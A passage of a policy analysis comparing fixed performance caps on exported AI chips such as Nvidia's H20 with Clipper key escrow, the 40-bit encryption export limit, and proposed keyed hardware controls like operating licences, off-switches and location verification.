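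Every extra step could introduce a mistake that an attacker could exploit. Abelson and colleagues pointed out that researchers had found several failures in Clipper even though the National Security Agency (NSA), perhaps the most capable cryptographic organisation in the world, had designed it. When the NSA later examined telephone switches that manufacturers had built to comply with wiretapping requirements, it found security problems in every model submitted.

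Performance caps create some complexity too. Nvidia has to develop and test additional products, and exporters have to classify them correctly. But they do this work before the chip is sold. Nobody has to authenticate requests at all hours, and a paperwork mistake does not give a stranger access to the customer's computer.

The objection about cost is harder to dismiss. The 1997 report lists the expense of running the agents, designing compatible products, supervising the system and using it. *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) adds that Clipper required dedicated hardware when software could increasingly encrypt data at almost no extra cost. AT&T, the only company to make a full product around the system, sold its Clipper telephone device for more than $1,000.

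A cap needs no staffed key centre, and Nvidia keeps the design cost down by adapting an existing die. But the buyer needs nearly seven H20s to match the computing speed of one H100, and has to house, power and connect them all. Any product that a government had persuaded a company to make worse would impose this kind of burden, with or without a key, so this part of the objection still applies to a cap.

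The Clinton administration wanted Clipper's users to have strong encryption, and the expense was an unwanted side effect. The burden of a capped chip is intended, because BIS restricts fast chips to make large-scale computing harder for Chinese buyers. The complaint that a capped chip costs its owner more is therefore an objection to the purpose of the export controls. It may be justified, but a different technical method that slowed the buyer down equally would not answer it.

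### Rival governments

In their 2015 paper, Abelson and colleagues called the complexities of legal jurisdiction perhaps the greatest impediment to exceptional access. If the United States could require a way into encrypted messages, other countries would ask for the same. Britain was promising legislation that would cover American companies, and China had hinted that it might require access too. Abelson and colleagues asked whether a British developer with users in China would have to let the Chinese police read those users' messages, and whether the Chinese and American governments would both need keys to traffic between their countries. They also doubted that French and German organisations would choose a system Washington could access if they could buy a local one it couldn't.

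These disputes are about sharing access. The H20's cap gives the US government no access to anything, so Beijing cannot demand equal access, and no one has to find an escrow agent that both governments trust.

Another government could still copy the policy. A country that made essential equipment for data centres, for example, might press its companies to sell slower versions to its rivals. This would be a harm of the American precedent, but a much narrower one than competing demands for keys, because the rivals' communications would remain private. Two governments' caps are also easier to reconcile than two escrow schemes, since a manufacturer can satisfy both caps by designing to the lower limit on each measure.

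A fixed performance cap gives foreign customers no technical reason to fear surveillance. They may still distrust a chip that the US government has influenced, even if its only known change is a lower speed, and China's questioning of Nvidia over the H20 suggests that some do.

### The flaw Blaze found

Blaze bypassed Clipper's access field by exploiting a weakness in how the chips checked it. A Clipper chip decrypted a call only after it received an access field that looked valid. The receiving chip did not have the sender's permanent key, so it could not confirm that the field contained the session key. It relied instead on a checksum, a short number calculated from other data to detect errors. This checksum was only 16 bits long, which allows 65,536 possible values.

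Blaze (1994), in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, showed that a sender could try random values for the access field until one passed the receiving chip's check. The chip would then decrypt the message normally, but officials who intercepted the field would recover only meaningless data from it. Blaze did this through the standard interface of a plug-in card that the NSA had given him, without opening the chip or breaking its secret cipher.

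The government replied within weeks. NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* quoted Blaze's estimate that the search took 28 minutes, far too long to set up a telephone call. It also observed that anyone wanting to evade a wiretap had simpler options, such as encrypting the call a second time with another device. Both points were fair, but a half-hour delay matters much less for email or stored files, and the government intended the plug-in card for those uses.

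NIST also noted, as Blaze had in his draft, that the technique did not help an eavesdropper read anybody's messages. An escrow system can fail because an outsider obtains the keys, which harms the users, or because a user evades the access mechanism, which harms only the authorities. A fixed cap has no equivalent of the first failure. If it fails, the owner has a faster chip than the US government meant to allow.

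Blaze's result is therefore the one technical finding against Clipper that applies directly to fixed caps, as a warning about enforcement. Clipper's designers expected users to have physical access to the device and a motive to defeat it, so they made the hardware resistant to tampering, but they missed a weakness that one researcher could exploit without tampering with the hardware. The owner of an H20 also has physical access to the chip and a motive to make it faster.

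Blaze wrote in 2011 that a sounder mechanism would probably not have saved Clipper, because the growing database of keys and the price of the hardware were more fundamental problems.

### What a buyer can verify

Government access to encrypted data was supposed to be secret from the person under investigation. Abelson and colleagues argued that escrow therefore removed the first line of defence against misuse, the vigilance of the key's owner. If an agent released a key by mistake, its owner would have no way of knowing. Clipper's users also had to trust a classified cipher inside a sealed chip, although a small panel of civilian experts had reviewed the cipher.

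A performance cap is much easier to check. Multiplying two 16,384 × 16,384 matrices takes about 8.8 trillion operations, counting multiplications and additions separately. At their published peak speeds, an H20 would finish in about 59 milliseconds and an H100 in about 9. Real chips run somewhat below their peaks, but the gap is too large to mistake one result for the other. A buyer can also test interconnect bandwidth by timing the transfer of a known amount of data between two chips.

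These tests let the buyer confirm that the chip is as fast as the seller promised and adjust the price accordingly. Repeating them a year later would show whether anyone had slowed the chip since. The tests cannot rule out a hidden off switch, because an unused switch does not affect speed. The buyer therefore needs other evidence to rule out controls beyond the cap.

### Chip controls that do use keys

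Several groups have proposed controls for AI chips that resemble escrow more closely. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2024), a Washington think tank, described "operating licenses" under which a chip would keep working only if the manufacturer or a regulator periodically renewed a licence key. An authority could withhold the key from anyone who had acquired the chip illegally. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) develops a similar idea, with thousands of small security blocks spread across each chip. The paper acknowledges that the scheme relies on secure management of the authorisation keys and the channels that deliver the licences.

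*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) goes further, describing devices that could enforce rules agreed between governments and receive new rules later. It warns that some optional mechanisms would let an authority "arbitrarily restrict particular users' chips", and that a state that secretly found a vulnerability might rapidly compromise a very large number of devices. The cryptographers had raised much the same concerns about escrow in 1997, citing abuse of authority and single points of failure.

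A few authors have come close to distinguishing these controls from fixed caps. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists networking limits, which restrict the bandwidth between chips, separately from remote enforcement, in which a chip slows down or stops unless its certificate is continually renewed. The table extends that distinction to location verification and Clipper.

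| | Clipper chip | Operating licence | Location verification | Fixed cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret it relies on | Device keys held by two agencies | Signing key held by the maker or a regulator | Key that lets the chip prove its identity | None |
| Channel after sale | Access field sent with each call | Regular licence renewals | Timed signals to and from the chip | None |
| What an outsider can learn | Content of calls | Whether the chip requests renewal | Approximate location | Nothing |
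| What an outsider can change | Nothing | Whether, or how fast, the chip runs | Nothing | Nothing |

In the chip debate, people have mostly cited Clipper as a warning about the controls in the two middle columns. In a second 2024 paper, CNAS noted Clipper's severe privacy and security vulnerabilities, but still recommended that the government speed up research into hardware controls. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which defends the location verification bill, answers critics who call the proposal "Clipper Chip 2.0". The group says that location software could not read the user's data, that companies would run the process openly, and that the chips would need no new hardware.

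The first two replies address what the cryptographers feared, but the point about hardware is weaker. Abelson and colleagues argued that escrow's problems came from the government's requirements, however engineers met them. By that reasoning, an off switch delivered in a software update would raise all the objections to escrow, while a cap made by permanently disabling circuits would raise few of them, even though it alters the hardware.

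Critics of the performance limits have generally had other complaints. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024), for example, calls semiconductor export controls "leaky proxies" for limits on military AI and predicts that Chinese companies will keep finding useful chips below each new threshold. This argument concerns whether caps work, and it would apply equally if they were perfectly safe for users.

### Why Nvidia can sell caps and reject kill switches

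David Reber Jr. wrote in an Nvidia blog post in early August 2025 that the company's chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) identifies Reber as Nvidia's chief security officer and a former US government cybersecurity official. He objected in particular to controls that could disable a chip remotely without the user's knowledge and consent. He considered optional features such as a phone's remote wipe acceptable because the user controls them.

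Reber's history of Clipper is slightly wrong. He wrote that the flaws researchers found could let "malicious parties" tamper with the software, but Blaze had shown how Clipper's own users could escape surveillance. The error barely affects the argument, because the danger of a central store of keys does not depend on Blaze's result.

The Nvidia post does not mention performance caps, but some of its criticisms, read literally, would apply to them. According to one heading, "hard-coded, single-point controls" are always a bad idea, and Reber described a kill switch as "a permanent flaw beyond user control". The H20's cap is also permanent and beyond the user's control. But his reasons, which concern hackers, secret access and loss of trust, apply only when somebody can act on the chip after the sale. He compared a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.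 By the same comparison, the H20 is a car with a smaller engine. It may be a poor purchase, but the dealer cannot control it after the sale.

The two positions are also commercially compatible. Caps affect only customers who buy export variants, and they can read the specifications before they pay. A kill switch might affect every owner of a leading Nvidia chip, including American cloud providers and hospitals. The company or a regulator would also have to guard the keys for as long as the chips were in use. Capped chips let Nvidia keep selling to China, but any suspicion of a kill switch threatened those sales.

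Nvidia has so much revenue at stake that its opposition to keyed controls is weak evidence that they are dangerous. Its willingness to sell capped chips is also no evidence that caps are harmless.

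## The case that some objections remain without a key

Cryptographers in the 1990s opposed both key escrow and the 40-bit limit on exported encryption, although the limit required no stored key. They objected that the government was pushing companies to sell worse products than engineers knew how to build. The same objection could be made against a performance cap on exported AI chips.

The export limit on encryption is a closer precedent for the H20 than the Clipper chip is. A software company in 1995 and Nvidia in 2023 faced much the same choice between applying for a licence that the government would probably refuse and selling foreign customers a weaker version. The regulator is also the same, since the Commerce Department took over encryption exports from the State Department at the end of 1996 and gave the work to its Bureau of Export Administration, which became BIS in 2002.

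### The 40-bit limit

An attacker who lacks the key to an encrypted message can try every possible key until one works. Each extra bit of key length doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and on average an attacker finds the right one after trying half of them.

The State Department made exceptions to the 40-bit limit for banking and for subsidiaries of American companies, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2001 report *Encryption Technology*. By 1996, 40-bit keys gave everyone else very little protection. Blaze, Diffie and colleagues estimated in *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (1996) that a programmable chip on a $400 card would find a 40-bit key in five hours on average, at eight cents per key. A company that spent $300,000 on custom chips could find one in 0.18 seconds.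 Clayton, in *Brute force attacks on cryptographic keys*, thought the figures for programmable chips were optimistic, but only by a couple of bits of key length, which would raise the price to perhaps 30 cents per key.

Public contests soon confirmed the danger. Clayton records that one team took eight days to break a 40-bit key in the summer of 1995, and that about 200 people working together broke another soon afterwards in 31.8 hours. In January 1997 Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, needed just under three and a half hours to decrypt a message that read "This is why you should use a longer key." He reported in *Last nail for US crypto export policy?* (1997) that he had used about 250 idle computers to test 100 billion keys per hour, so he must have searched about a third of the possible keys.

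Customers who got 40-bit encryption or an H20 received a weaker product without the savings that would normally explain it. Blaze and colleagues pointed out that encrypting data with a 128-bit key typically takes little more computing than encrypting it with a 40-bit key. The H20's die is apparently the same size as the H100's.

The limit also affected Americans, although the government never restricted domestic use of encryption. The Congressional Research Service reported that most companies were reluctant to develop separate domestic and export versions, so the export rules influenced what American customers could buy. This has not happened with AI chips. Nvidia can slow a finished die for one market and sell the same design at full speed in another.

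In December 1996 the administration raised the limit to 56 bits for companies that promised to develop key escrow. In January 2000 the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* went further. It allowed companies to export encryption of any key length to non-government users, usually after a technical review, except in seven countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism. It also let them export retail products to foreign governments.

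Peter Trei, who helped design the key-breaking contests, believed they had been important in bringing about this change. He had an interest in thinking so, and the contests were not the only pressure on the government. Industry and privacy groups were lobbying Congress, and the number of foreign competitors was growing. The Congressional Research Service cites a 1997 survey that found 656 foreign encryption products from 29 countries, and a 1999 study that found more than 800 from 35.

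### FREAK and Logjam

The new rule left the old encryption in software that was already in use. When a browser opens a secure connection to a website, the browser and the server first agree on an encryption method that both support. Many web servers had offered export-grade methods to serve foreign customers, and some still did 15 years after the rule changed.

Two discoveries in 2015 concerned the public keys that computers use to set up a shared secret key. These keys must be much longer than secret keys to give the same protection, but export-grade ones had only 512 bits. Clayton's survey, last updated in 2001, already listed a 512-bit public key that researchers had broken using 292 computers and a Cray supercomputer.

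A team led by Karthikeyan Bhargavan at INRIA, a French research institute, discovered the first flaw, FREAK. An attacker who could intercept a connection could make a vulnerable browser and server fall back to export-grade encryption, which the attacker could then break. The user would probably not have noticed. FREAK depended on bugs in particular browsers, including versions of Safari, Internet Explorer and Chrome. The second flaw, Logjam, was in the connection protocol and affected all modern browsers.

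Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) measured the reach of FREAK by scanning the internet for servers that still accepted the export-grade methods. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015) did the same for Logjam in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*.

| Share of servers vulnerable when researchers announced the flaw | FREAK (March 2015) | Logjam (May 2015) |
|---|---|---|
| Websites at the million most popular domains | 9.6% | 8.4% |
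| Websites with certificates that browsers trust | 36.7% | 3.4% |
| All secure web servers | 26.3% | No figure |
| Mail servers | No figure | 14.8% |

These percentages count servers, not victims of data theft. For FREAK, the visitor also needed a vulnerable browser, as the technology site LWN pointed out. Many operators acted quickly, and in later scans by Durumeric and colleagues the share of trusted websites at risk had fallen from 36.7 to 6.5 per cent. Sites still accepting the old keys on 10 March included those of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the University of Michigan, where the scan researchers worked. FREAK had also affected the website of the National Security Agency, which, according to LWN, had mandated the export-grade keys.

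*Imperfect Forward Secrecy* also warned that a government could probably break some widely shared 1,024-bit settings, which would expose many more connections. Those settings were not export-grade, so this warning is not evidence against the export limit.

### Weak keys and slow chips

The two findings support a general argument against deliberate weakness. A government restricted a product for foreigners and later reversed the policy, but the restriction still endangered its own citizens 15 years later. Nobody had to steal an escrowed key for this to happen. An opponent of performance caps could reasonably ask why the same thing would not happen with chips.

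The main reason is that a weak key exposes its user's data, while a slow chip does not. A stranger could break a 40-bit key and read a customer's messages for less than a dollar, but the owner of an H20 can encrypt data as strongly as the owner of an H100. The 40-bit limit was in effect a crude form of exceptional access. It let American agencies read foreign messages without an escrowed key, so anyone else with modest equipment could read them too.

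A 40-bit key limit also weakens encryption far more than the H20's cap weakens the chip. Cutting a key from 128 bits to 40 reduces the work of guessing it by a factor of 2^88, or about 3 × 10^26, while the cap reduces the chip's computing speed by a factor of 6.7. Encryption that weak cannot keep data secret, which is its only purpose. An H20 still performs the same calculations as an H100, only more slowly, and the buyer can make up much of the difference by adding chips or waiting.

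Weak encryption gets worse with age, because attackers' computers improve and an eavesdropper can store messages to decrypt later. In 18 months the time needed to break a 40-bit key fell from eight days to a few hours. An aging H20 falls further behind newer chips, but that doesn't make its owner's data less safe. Slow chips could still harm security indirectly, for instance if a company could no longer afford to check as much of its network traffic for intruders, but any increase in the price of computing would have the same effect.

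FREAK and Logjam were dangerous because weak encryption methods survived in widely used software, and an attacker could force a connection to use them. Selling a capped H20 to a customer in Shanghai does not slow down an H100 in Texas. But a similar risk could arise if a maker enforced its caps through firmware, the built-in software that runs a chip, and shipped the same firmware to all its customers. An intruder might then find a way to switch on the slow mode in a chip meant to run at full speed. This risk is hypothetical, and a maker could avoid it by permanently disabling circuits in only the capped chips.

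### China's questions about the H20

When the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025, it asked about "backdoor safety risks" rather than speed, as Fortune reported. Its notice, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. It also cited unnamed American experts, who had supposedly revealed that Nvidia's technologies for tracking and remote shutdown were already mature. The regulator did not identify any flaw found in an H20.

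China's cyberspace watchdog told Nvidia to explain the security risks of its H20 chip and submit supporting material, according to Yicai's *China's Cyberspace Watchdog Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Security Risks* (2025). A company spokesperson replied that Nvidia's chips had no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them". CTV News, which carried the statement, reported that the meeting came about two weeks after the Trump administration had allowed H20 sales to resume. Washington had blocked the sales in April, and Nvidia had written off $4.5 billion of inventory.

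Beijing then discouraged purchases. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025), which relied on anonymous sources, reported on 12 August that the authorities had sent notices to a range of companies in the previous few weeks. The notices warned most strongly against using the chips for government or national security work. IBTimes UK's *Inside Nvidia–China Fallout* named ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent among the companies concerned, and said that Nvidia might halt production of the chip. On 21 August Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company had "put to rest" the question of backdoors.

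Chinese companies kept using Nvidia's chips. Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026) reports that in one quarter of 2026 Nvidia shipped China $2.4 billion of licensed data centre products from the generation that includes the H20. The total also covers the faster H200, so it does not show how many H20s Chinese companies were still buying. By 17 November Nvidia had stopped these shipments. Chen Jing, an analyst the newspaper interviewed, thought the H20s and H200s already in China could sustain companies' current operations for another six to 12 months.

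The regulator's motives were probably mixed. A government that feared remote control would worry most about official and military work, and the notices fit that pattern. But IBTimes UK also reports that a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster had called the H20 outdated as well as unsafe. The complaint that the chip is outdated is unrelated to backdoors, though it would help Chinese chipmakers.

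Whatever the regulator's motives, its request was very hard to meet, because speed tests cannot rule out a hidden function. Even if Nvidia handed over its design files and firmware, at some risk to its trade secrets, the regulator would still have to confirm that they matched the chips in Chinese data centres. Taking a few chips apart to examine them would destroy those chips and reveal nothing about the firmware in the rest. Keeping a data centre off the internet would block most remote commands but not a hidden timer, and many customers need the connection.

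The argument that a cap avoids the objections to escrow depends on the chip having no key, and the buyer has to take that on trust. A cap with no key may be perfectly safe, but a foreign customer has little way of knowing that the cap is the only restriction in the chip. This problem weakens the case for caps more than any comparison with 40-bit encryption does.

Buyers cannot prove that any advanced chip is free of hidden functions, whether it is an uncapped H100 sold to a Chinese buyer or a Chinese chip sold to an American one, but the H20 gives its buyers two additional reasons for suspicion. Its existence shows that Nvidia changes its products in response to American policy. Nvidia also makes it specifically for Chinese data centres, as CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* notes, so it could contain a hidden function that affects no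 American customers.

The second reason is weaker if the H20 shares its die with the H100. Any secret circuit in the silicon would then also be in chips that American cloud companies and government laboratories own, so building one would be reckless. Firmware is easier to vary between products, but a maker that wanted to reassure foreign buyers could use the same firmware for all its chips and let outside experts inspect it. Shared firmware would be safe only if the cap did not depend on it.

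### The burden on lawful users

A cap also slows people whom the American government has no reason to fear, such as the staff of a Chinese hospital. The 40-bit limit similarly weakened protection for ordinary foreign customers so that American agencies could read the messages of a few.

The burden may be harder to escape with chips than with encryption software. At least 167 of the foreign encryption products in the 1999 study used strong encryption, and people could download some 128-bit software from the internet, which is impossible with a chip like the H100. Chen told Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, that processors from Huawei and Cambricon could already do much of the work of running trained models. Training was more difficult, because thousands of chips have to work together reliably for months, and a company that changes hardware also has to adapt its software. The shortage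 of substitutes helps make the American restrictions effective, but it also makes them burdensome for lawful users.

The burden on those users depends on what they could otherwise buy. Compared with an unrestricted H100, the H20 is much worse for training and for processing long documents, though the cap may make little difference when a model is generating replies, because the H20's memory is faster than the H100's. Access to the H20 is a benefit if the alternative is a complete ban. Chen's remarks concerned a halt in deliveries, and the difficulties he described would be greater for a company that could get no Nvidia chips than for one that could buy slow ones.

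A government could also reduce the burden by treating users differently, as the United States did with encryption in 2000. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Fact Sheet* (2000), a private company abroad could receive encryption of any strength, while a foreign government still needed a licence for products outside the retail category. An equivalent rule for chips would let Chinese hospitals buy H100s but not the Chinese army. BIS has argued that China's merging of civilian and military industry makes such distinctions unreliable. That is a serious reason for a general limit, but it still leaves the hospital without the chips because officials cannot distinguish it from other buyers with enough confidence.

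### Whether caps lead to design mandates

In 1996 the Clinton administration used an export cap on key length, which itself required no escrow, to encourage companies to build escrow into their products. The Office of the Vice President's *Statement of the Vice President* (1996) offered to let companies export 56-bit encryption if they committed to "key recovery", the administration's new name for escrow. The government would renew the six-month licences only if companies met agreed milestones. After two years it would no longer permit exports of 56-bit products without key recovery. Products with key recovery would face no limit on key length. EPIC observed that earlier proposals had made the same kind of offer.

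A critic of performance caps could plausibly warn that an export threshold gives the government something to trade. If Washington wanted location tracking or remote switches in AI chips, it could let companies that agreed to install them export faster chips. The original cap would still have no key, but it would have helped bring about controls that have one.

However, the bargaining power comes from export licensing, and a cap is only one response to it. A government that banned every AI chip would have even more to offer in return for a tracking device. A cap also interferes less with a chip's design than an order to add a component. Nvidia could choose how to stay below the threshold, and it changed its approach completely between the H800 and the H20.

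The 1996 bargain also failed. According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration insisted on key recovery for strong encryption only until 1998, and the 2000 rule allowed unlimited key lengths without it. A government might still have more success using the same tactic with chips. Encryption companies could point to hundreds of foreign rivals selling products without escrow, while Nvidia's foreign competitors are fewer and, for training at least, harder to switch to.

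The precedent can do damage even if American politicians' proposals fail. In July 2025, no law required tracking devices in AI chips, but proposals for them were enough for the Chinese regulator to question a chip that, according to Nvidia, had none.

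## Whether to tighten caps, drop them or make them adjustable

Many of the tracking and shutdown proposals that worried the Chinese regulator come from people who think fixed caps are too crude. Others want to lower the caps, or to narrow the limits so that fewer chips need capping. The choice matters for the comparison with key escrow because an adjustable limit needs a key, while a fixed cap doesn't, even if it is lowered.

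### Lower limits

When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rewrote the test in 2023, it said the tighter limits would protect national security by further restricting China's ability to obtain technology for its military. Exporters asked for more notice of new rules, but BIS replied that delaying the 2022 rule by six months would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile supercomputer parts.

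Supporters of this approach can cite the results, since the H20 has far less computing speed than the H800. But Chinese developers may not have lost as much computing power overall, because they could buy more chips or obtain restricted ones illegally.

The main proposal in Congress to tighten the caps is the AI Overwatch Act. It would block sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Blackwell is the generation after the H200, which Washington allows into China case by case. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent sees no need for further restrictions on older chips, ABC News reported in November (*Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026). His view is compatible with a ban on Blackwell but not with a general lowering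 of the threshold.

### Narrower limits

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2024), or SIA, whose members account for more than 99 per cent of the American chip industry's revenue, criticised the 2023 revision in comments to BIS. It accepted the need to protect national security and did not ask BIS to abolish the limits, but it wanted narrower controls that other countries shared.

The association argued that a lower limit would encourage Chinese competitors to invest. If a limit covers only the most advanced chips, a Chinese company has little commercial reason to spend heavily on catching up, because the market for those chips is small, the technology keeps advancing, and the company can make money more easily by selling cheap products at home. A lower limit removes American rivals from a much larger part of the market, which makes heavy investment worthwhile. The association also said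 that foreign customers not covered by the rules were already avoiding American components in case future controls interrupted their supplies.

The SIA also stressed the cost to American firms, which make more than 80 per cent of their sales overseas and made 35 per cent in China alone in 2022. It argued that this revenue pays for the research that keeps them ahead. But those figures cover every kind of semiconductor, including the simple chips in cars and household appliances, so they are a poor guide to the cost of limiting AI chips. The SIA's argument about competitors does not depend on these totals and is harder to dismiss, though some of its evidence concerns factory equipment. Chinese suppliers of that equipment won nearly half of the tenders from Chinese chip factories in the first eight months of 2023. The Chinese government already wanted self-sufficiency in chips, and might have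 supported domestic suppliers whatever the United States did.

Two of the association's requests would have loosened the limits directly. One was for BIS to exempt chips that anyone can buy from stock and install without much help, modelled on an existing exemption for software. The reasoning is that a government cannot effectively control what shops sell to the public. The exemption would have applied mainly to gaming cards, but *Whack-a-Chip* notes that journalists have reported Chinese companies using them for AI.

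The Semiconductor Industry Association's other request was to let exporters sell datacentre chips with a TPP below 4,800 and a performance density of 5.92 or more by notifying BIS instead of applying for a full licence. It saw no "logical reason" why high density should prevent this, although BIS had given one, which was to stop buyers from combining many small, dense chips. The request was still fairly modest, because BIS could have refused a sale to China after receiving the notification.

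The chip industry thinks a sufficiently narrow limit could work, but three researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, doubt that hardware limits are reliable at all. Their paper, *Whack-a-Chip*, calls performance thresholds "deeply flawed" and says they take no account of what people do with the models they train. It argues that more efficient software lets developers get around a limit on TPP. Its main example is a large model that the Chinese company Tencent trained on H20s.

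The complaint that thresholds ignore use could also support the opposite policy. If a cap is crude because it slows every customer equally, engineers could try to build chips that restrict only some customers or some kinds of work.

### A limit on the size of a cluster

In the 2023 rule, BIS asked the public to help design technical measures of this kind that would stop buyers from linking enough restricted chips to train large models that might have dangerous capabilities. It could then exempt chips with such a measure from 3A090, however fast they were.

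The Bureau of Industry and Security gave the example of a maker selling a set of up to 256 AI chips with the ordinary processors and network cards they need. The chips could exchange data with one another at high speed, but either the data the set sends outside or the data it receives would be limited to 1 gigabyte per second.

A set of 256 H100s has the TPP of about 1,700 H20s, which would be ample for most hospitals. Joining two sets would be much less useful. Suppose a company trains the 25-billion-weight model from the earlier example on two sets, each working on half the data. The corrections to the weights take up about 50 gigabytes, so each set needs at least 50 seconds to send them to the other. If the calculation for each step takes one second, the chips are idle 98 per cent of the time. The company could reduce the delay by exchanging corrections less often or compressing them,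 but it would have to reduce it a great deal.

For this to work, the chips must recognise the other members of their set. In the BIS example, each chip has a private key inside a tamperproof circuit and uses it to sign messages to the others. A digital signature is a number that only the private key's holder can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. Equipment that failed the check would presumably get only the slow connection.

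The design therefore does use private keys, and an owner who extracted one might be able to pass off extra chips as members of the set and build a larger cluster. But no agency has to store copies of the keys, and nobody has to send the chips instructions after sale. Stealing a key would mainly damage the export policy, much as Blaze's discovery helped Clipper's users evade wiretaps without exposing their calls to strangers.

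BIS asked for specific designs that would be difficult to circumvent, with estimates of their cost, development time and likely demand. In reply, the Semiconductor Industry Association predicted that such mechanisms would put customers off American chips, because buyers would worry about privacy and US government surveillance. It also thought it highly unlikely that anyone could use them to track the more than one trillion semiconductors the industry ships each year.

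The remark about tracking does not apply to the BIS example, which involves no tracking and would cover only a tiny share of those chips. The warning about customers' fears was better founded, because eighteen months later the Chinese regulator questioned Nvidia about the H20, citing tracking proposals that Congress had not passed.

### A chip with a computing allowance

Other designs, including CNAS's 2024 proposal for operating licences, would let an authority change a chip's limit after the sale. Another comes from RAND, an American research organisation, and is summarised in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. The H100 already has counters that record its operations, its memory use and the data it exchanges with other chips. Engineers could add circuits that enforce a maximum for each counter, set by a licence. This would be the cheapest approach because it builds on existing hardware.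 The paper also describes it as the weakest against a hostile owner, since firmware can reach the counters and Nvidia designed them for finding faults.

The design in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* needs new circuits. From the description in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, it would work roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer builds thousands of small security blocks into the chip and writes a public key into their permanent memory. A licensing authority keeps the matching private key.
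2. When the chip needs a licence, a block generates a random number from electrical noise, and the owner sends it to the authority.
3. The authority decides whether to approve the customer. If it does, it uses its private key to sign a licence that contains the random number and an allowance of computation.
4. The block checks the signature with the public key. It rejects old licences, because their random numbers no longer match.
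5. The block deducts from the allowance as the chip works. When the allowance runs out, the block disables circuits that the chip needs in order to run.

A designer could change the last step so that the chip dropped to the speed of an H20 instead of stopping. Only approved customers would then have a fast chip, and customers without a licence would have a capped one. If the authority gave a Chinese hospital an allowance of 10^21 operations, an H100 running at its peak speed would use it up in about 12 days, and an H20 would take 78 days.

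The blocks add little hardware, since each needs fewer than 40,000 transistors and 10,000 of them would amount to at most half a per cent of the H100's 80 billion. The chip also stores no secret that could be used to forge a licence. A thief who took it apart would find the public key, which can check signatures but not create them.

Anyone who stole the authority's private key could license as many smuggled chips as they liked. Because the manufacturer fixes the public key when it makes the chip, the authority could not switch to a new key after a theft unless the designers had included spare keys. The key's legitimate holder could also refuse to renew a customer's licence during a trade dispute.

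The allowance also does not restrict what the customer does with the chip. The hospital could use its 10^21 operations to analyze medical scans or to simulate a weapon, and the blocks would count both the same way. The authority may ask about the intended use before it signs, but after that it relies on the customer's honesty.

### A processor that checks the work

A system can restrict particular uses only if some part of it examines the computation. In the flexible-guarantee design, a "guarantee processor" sits with the AI chip inside a tamper-proof enclosure and monitors all the instructions and data going in and out. It could, for example, count the operations in a training run and enforce whatever rules governments had agreed.

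The processor could do this without sending the owner's data to anyone. But it would have access to everything the chip processed, and whoever updated its rules would decide what it looked for and what it blocked. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* discusses protecting against abuse by requiring several approvers to agree to each update, with a baseline set of rules for the processor to fall back on.

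Rival governments would also have to trust the hardware. The paper mentions speculation that the NSA deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, and it suggests open designs in which engineers from different countries justify every choice. If governments could not cooperate that closely, two rival blocs could each make their own guarantee processor. All traffic would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed, so a backdoor in one processor would not be enough to break the rules. Either bloc could still shut the chip down remotely by making its own processor's output differ.

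Governments would then need to check that factories had followed the design. The paper proposes extensive tests on a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. If an attacker slips *n* altered devices into production and inspectors test a fraction *p* of the output, the chance that they test at least one altered device is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At one in a thousand, the chance is 63 per cent if there are 1,000 altered devices but less than 10 per cent if there are 100, so sampling is better at exposing large schemes than small ones.

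The same inspections could help reassure buyers of chips with fixed caps. If Nvidia were willing to publish the H20's design, inspectors could pick H20s at random and compare their circuits with it. They would have to check the firmware separately, but the inspections would still give the Chinese regulator much more evidence than Nvidia's denials.

None of these more ambitious designs is nearly ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites CNAS's estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop fully secure mechanisms, and the new chips would need another four years to become sufficiently widespread. If work began at the end of 2026, the chips would reach that point between 2032 and 2034. The paper also argues that designers should aim to make tampering visible instead of impossible, as nuclear inspectors do with their seals. That standard is more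 realistic, but it works only if somebody can regularly examine the chips.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, is less ambitious. It would require some way to check a chip's location, to detect smuggling, but would not change the chip's speed. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the options are data centre inspections, company statements and location signals from the chip itself.

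The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main provisions. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported covered chips. The department would choose among software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, and a single measure would be enough. Periodic audits at the customer's site would count.

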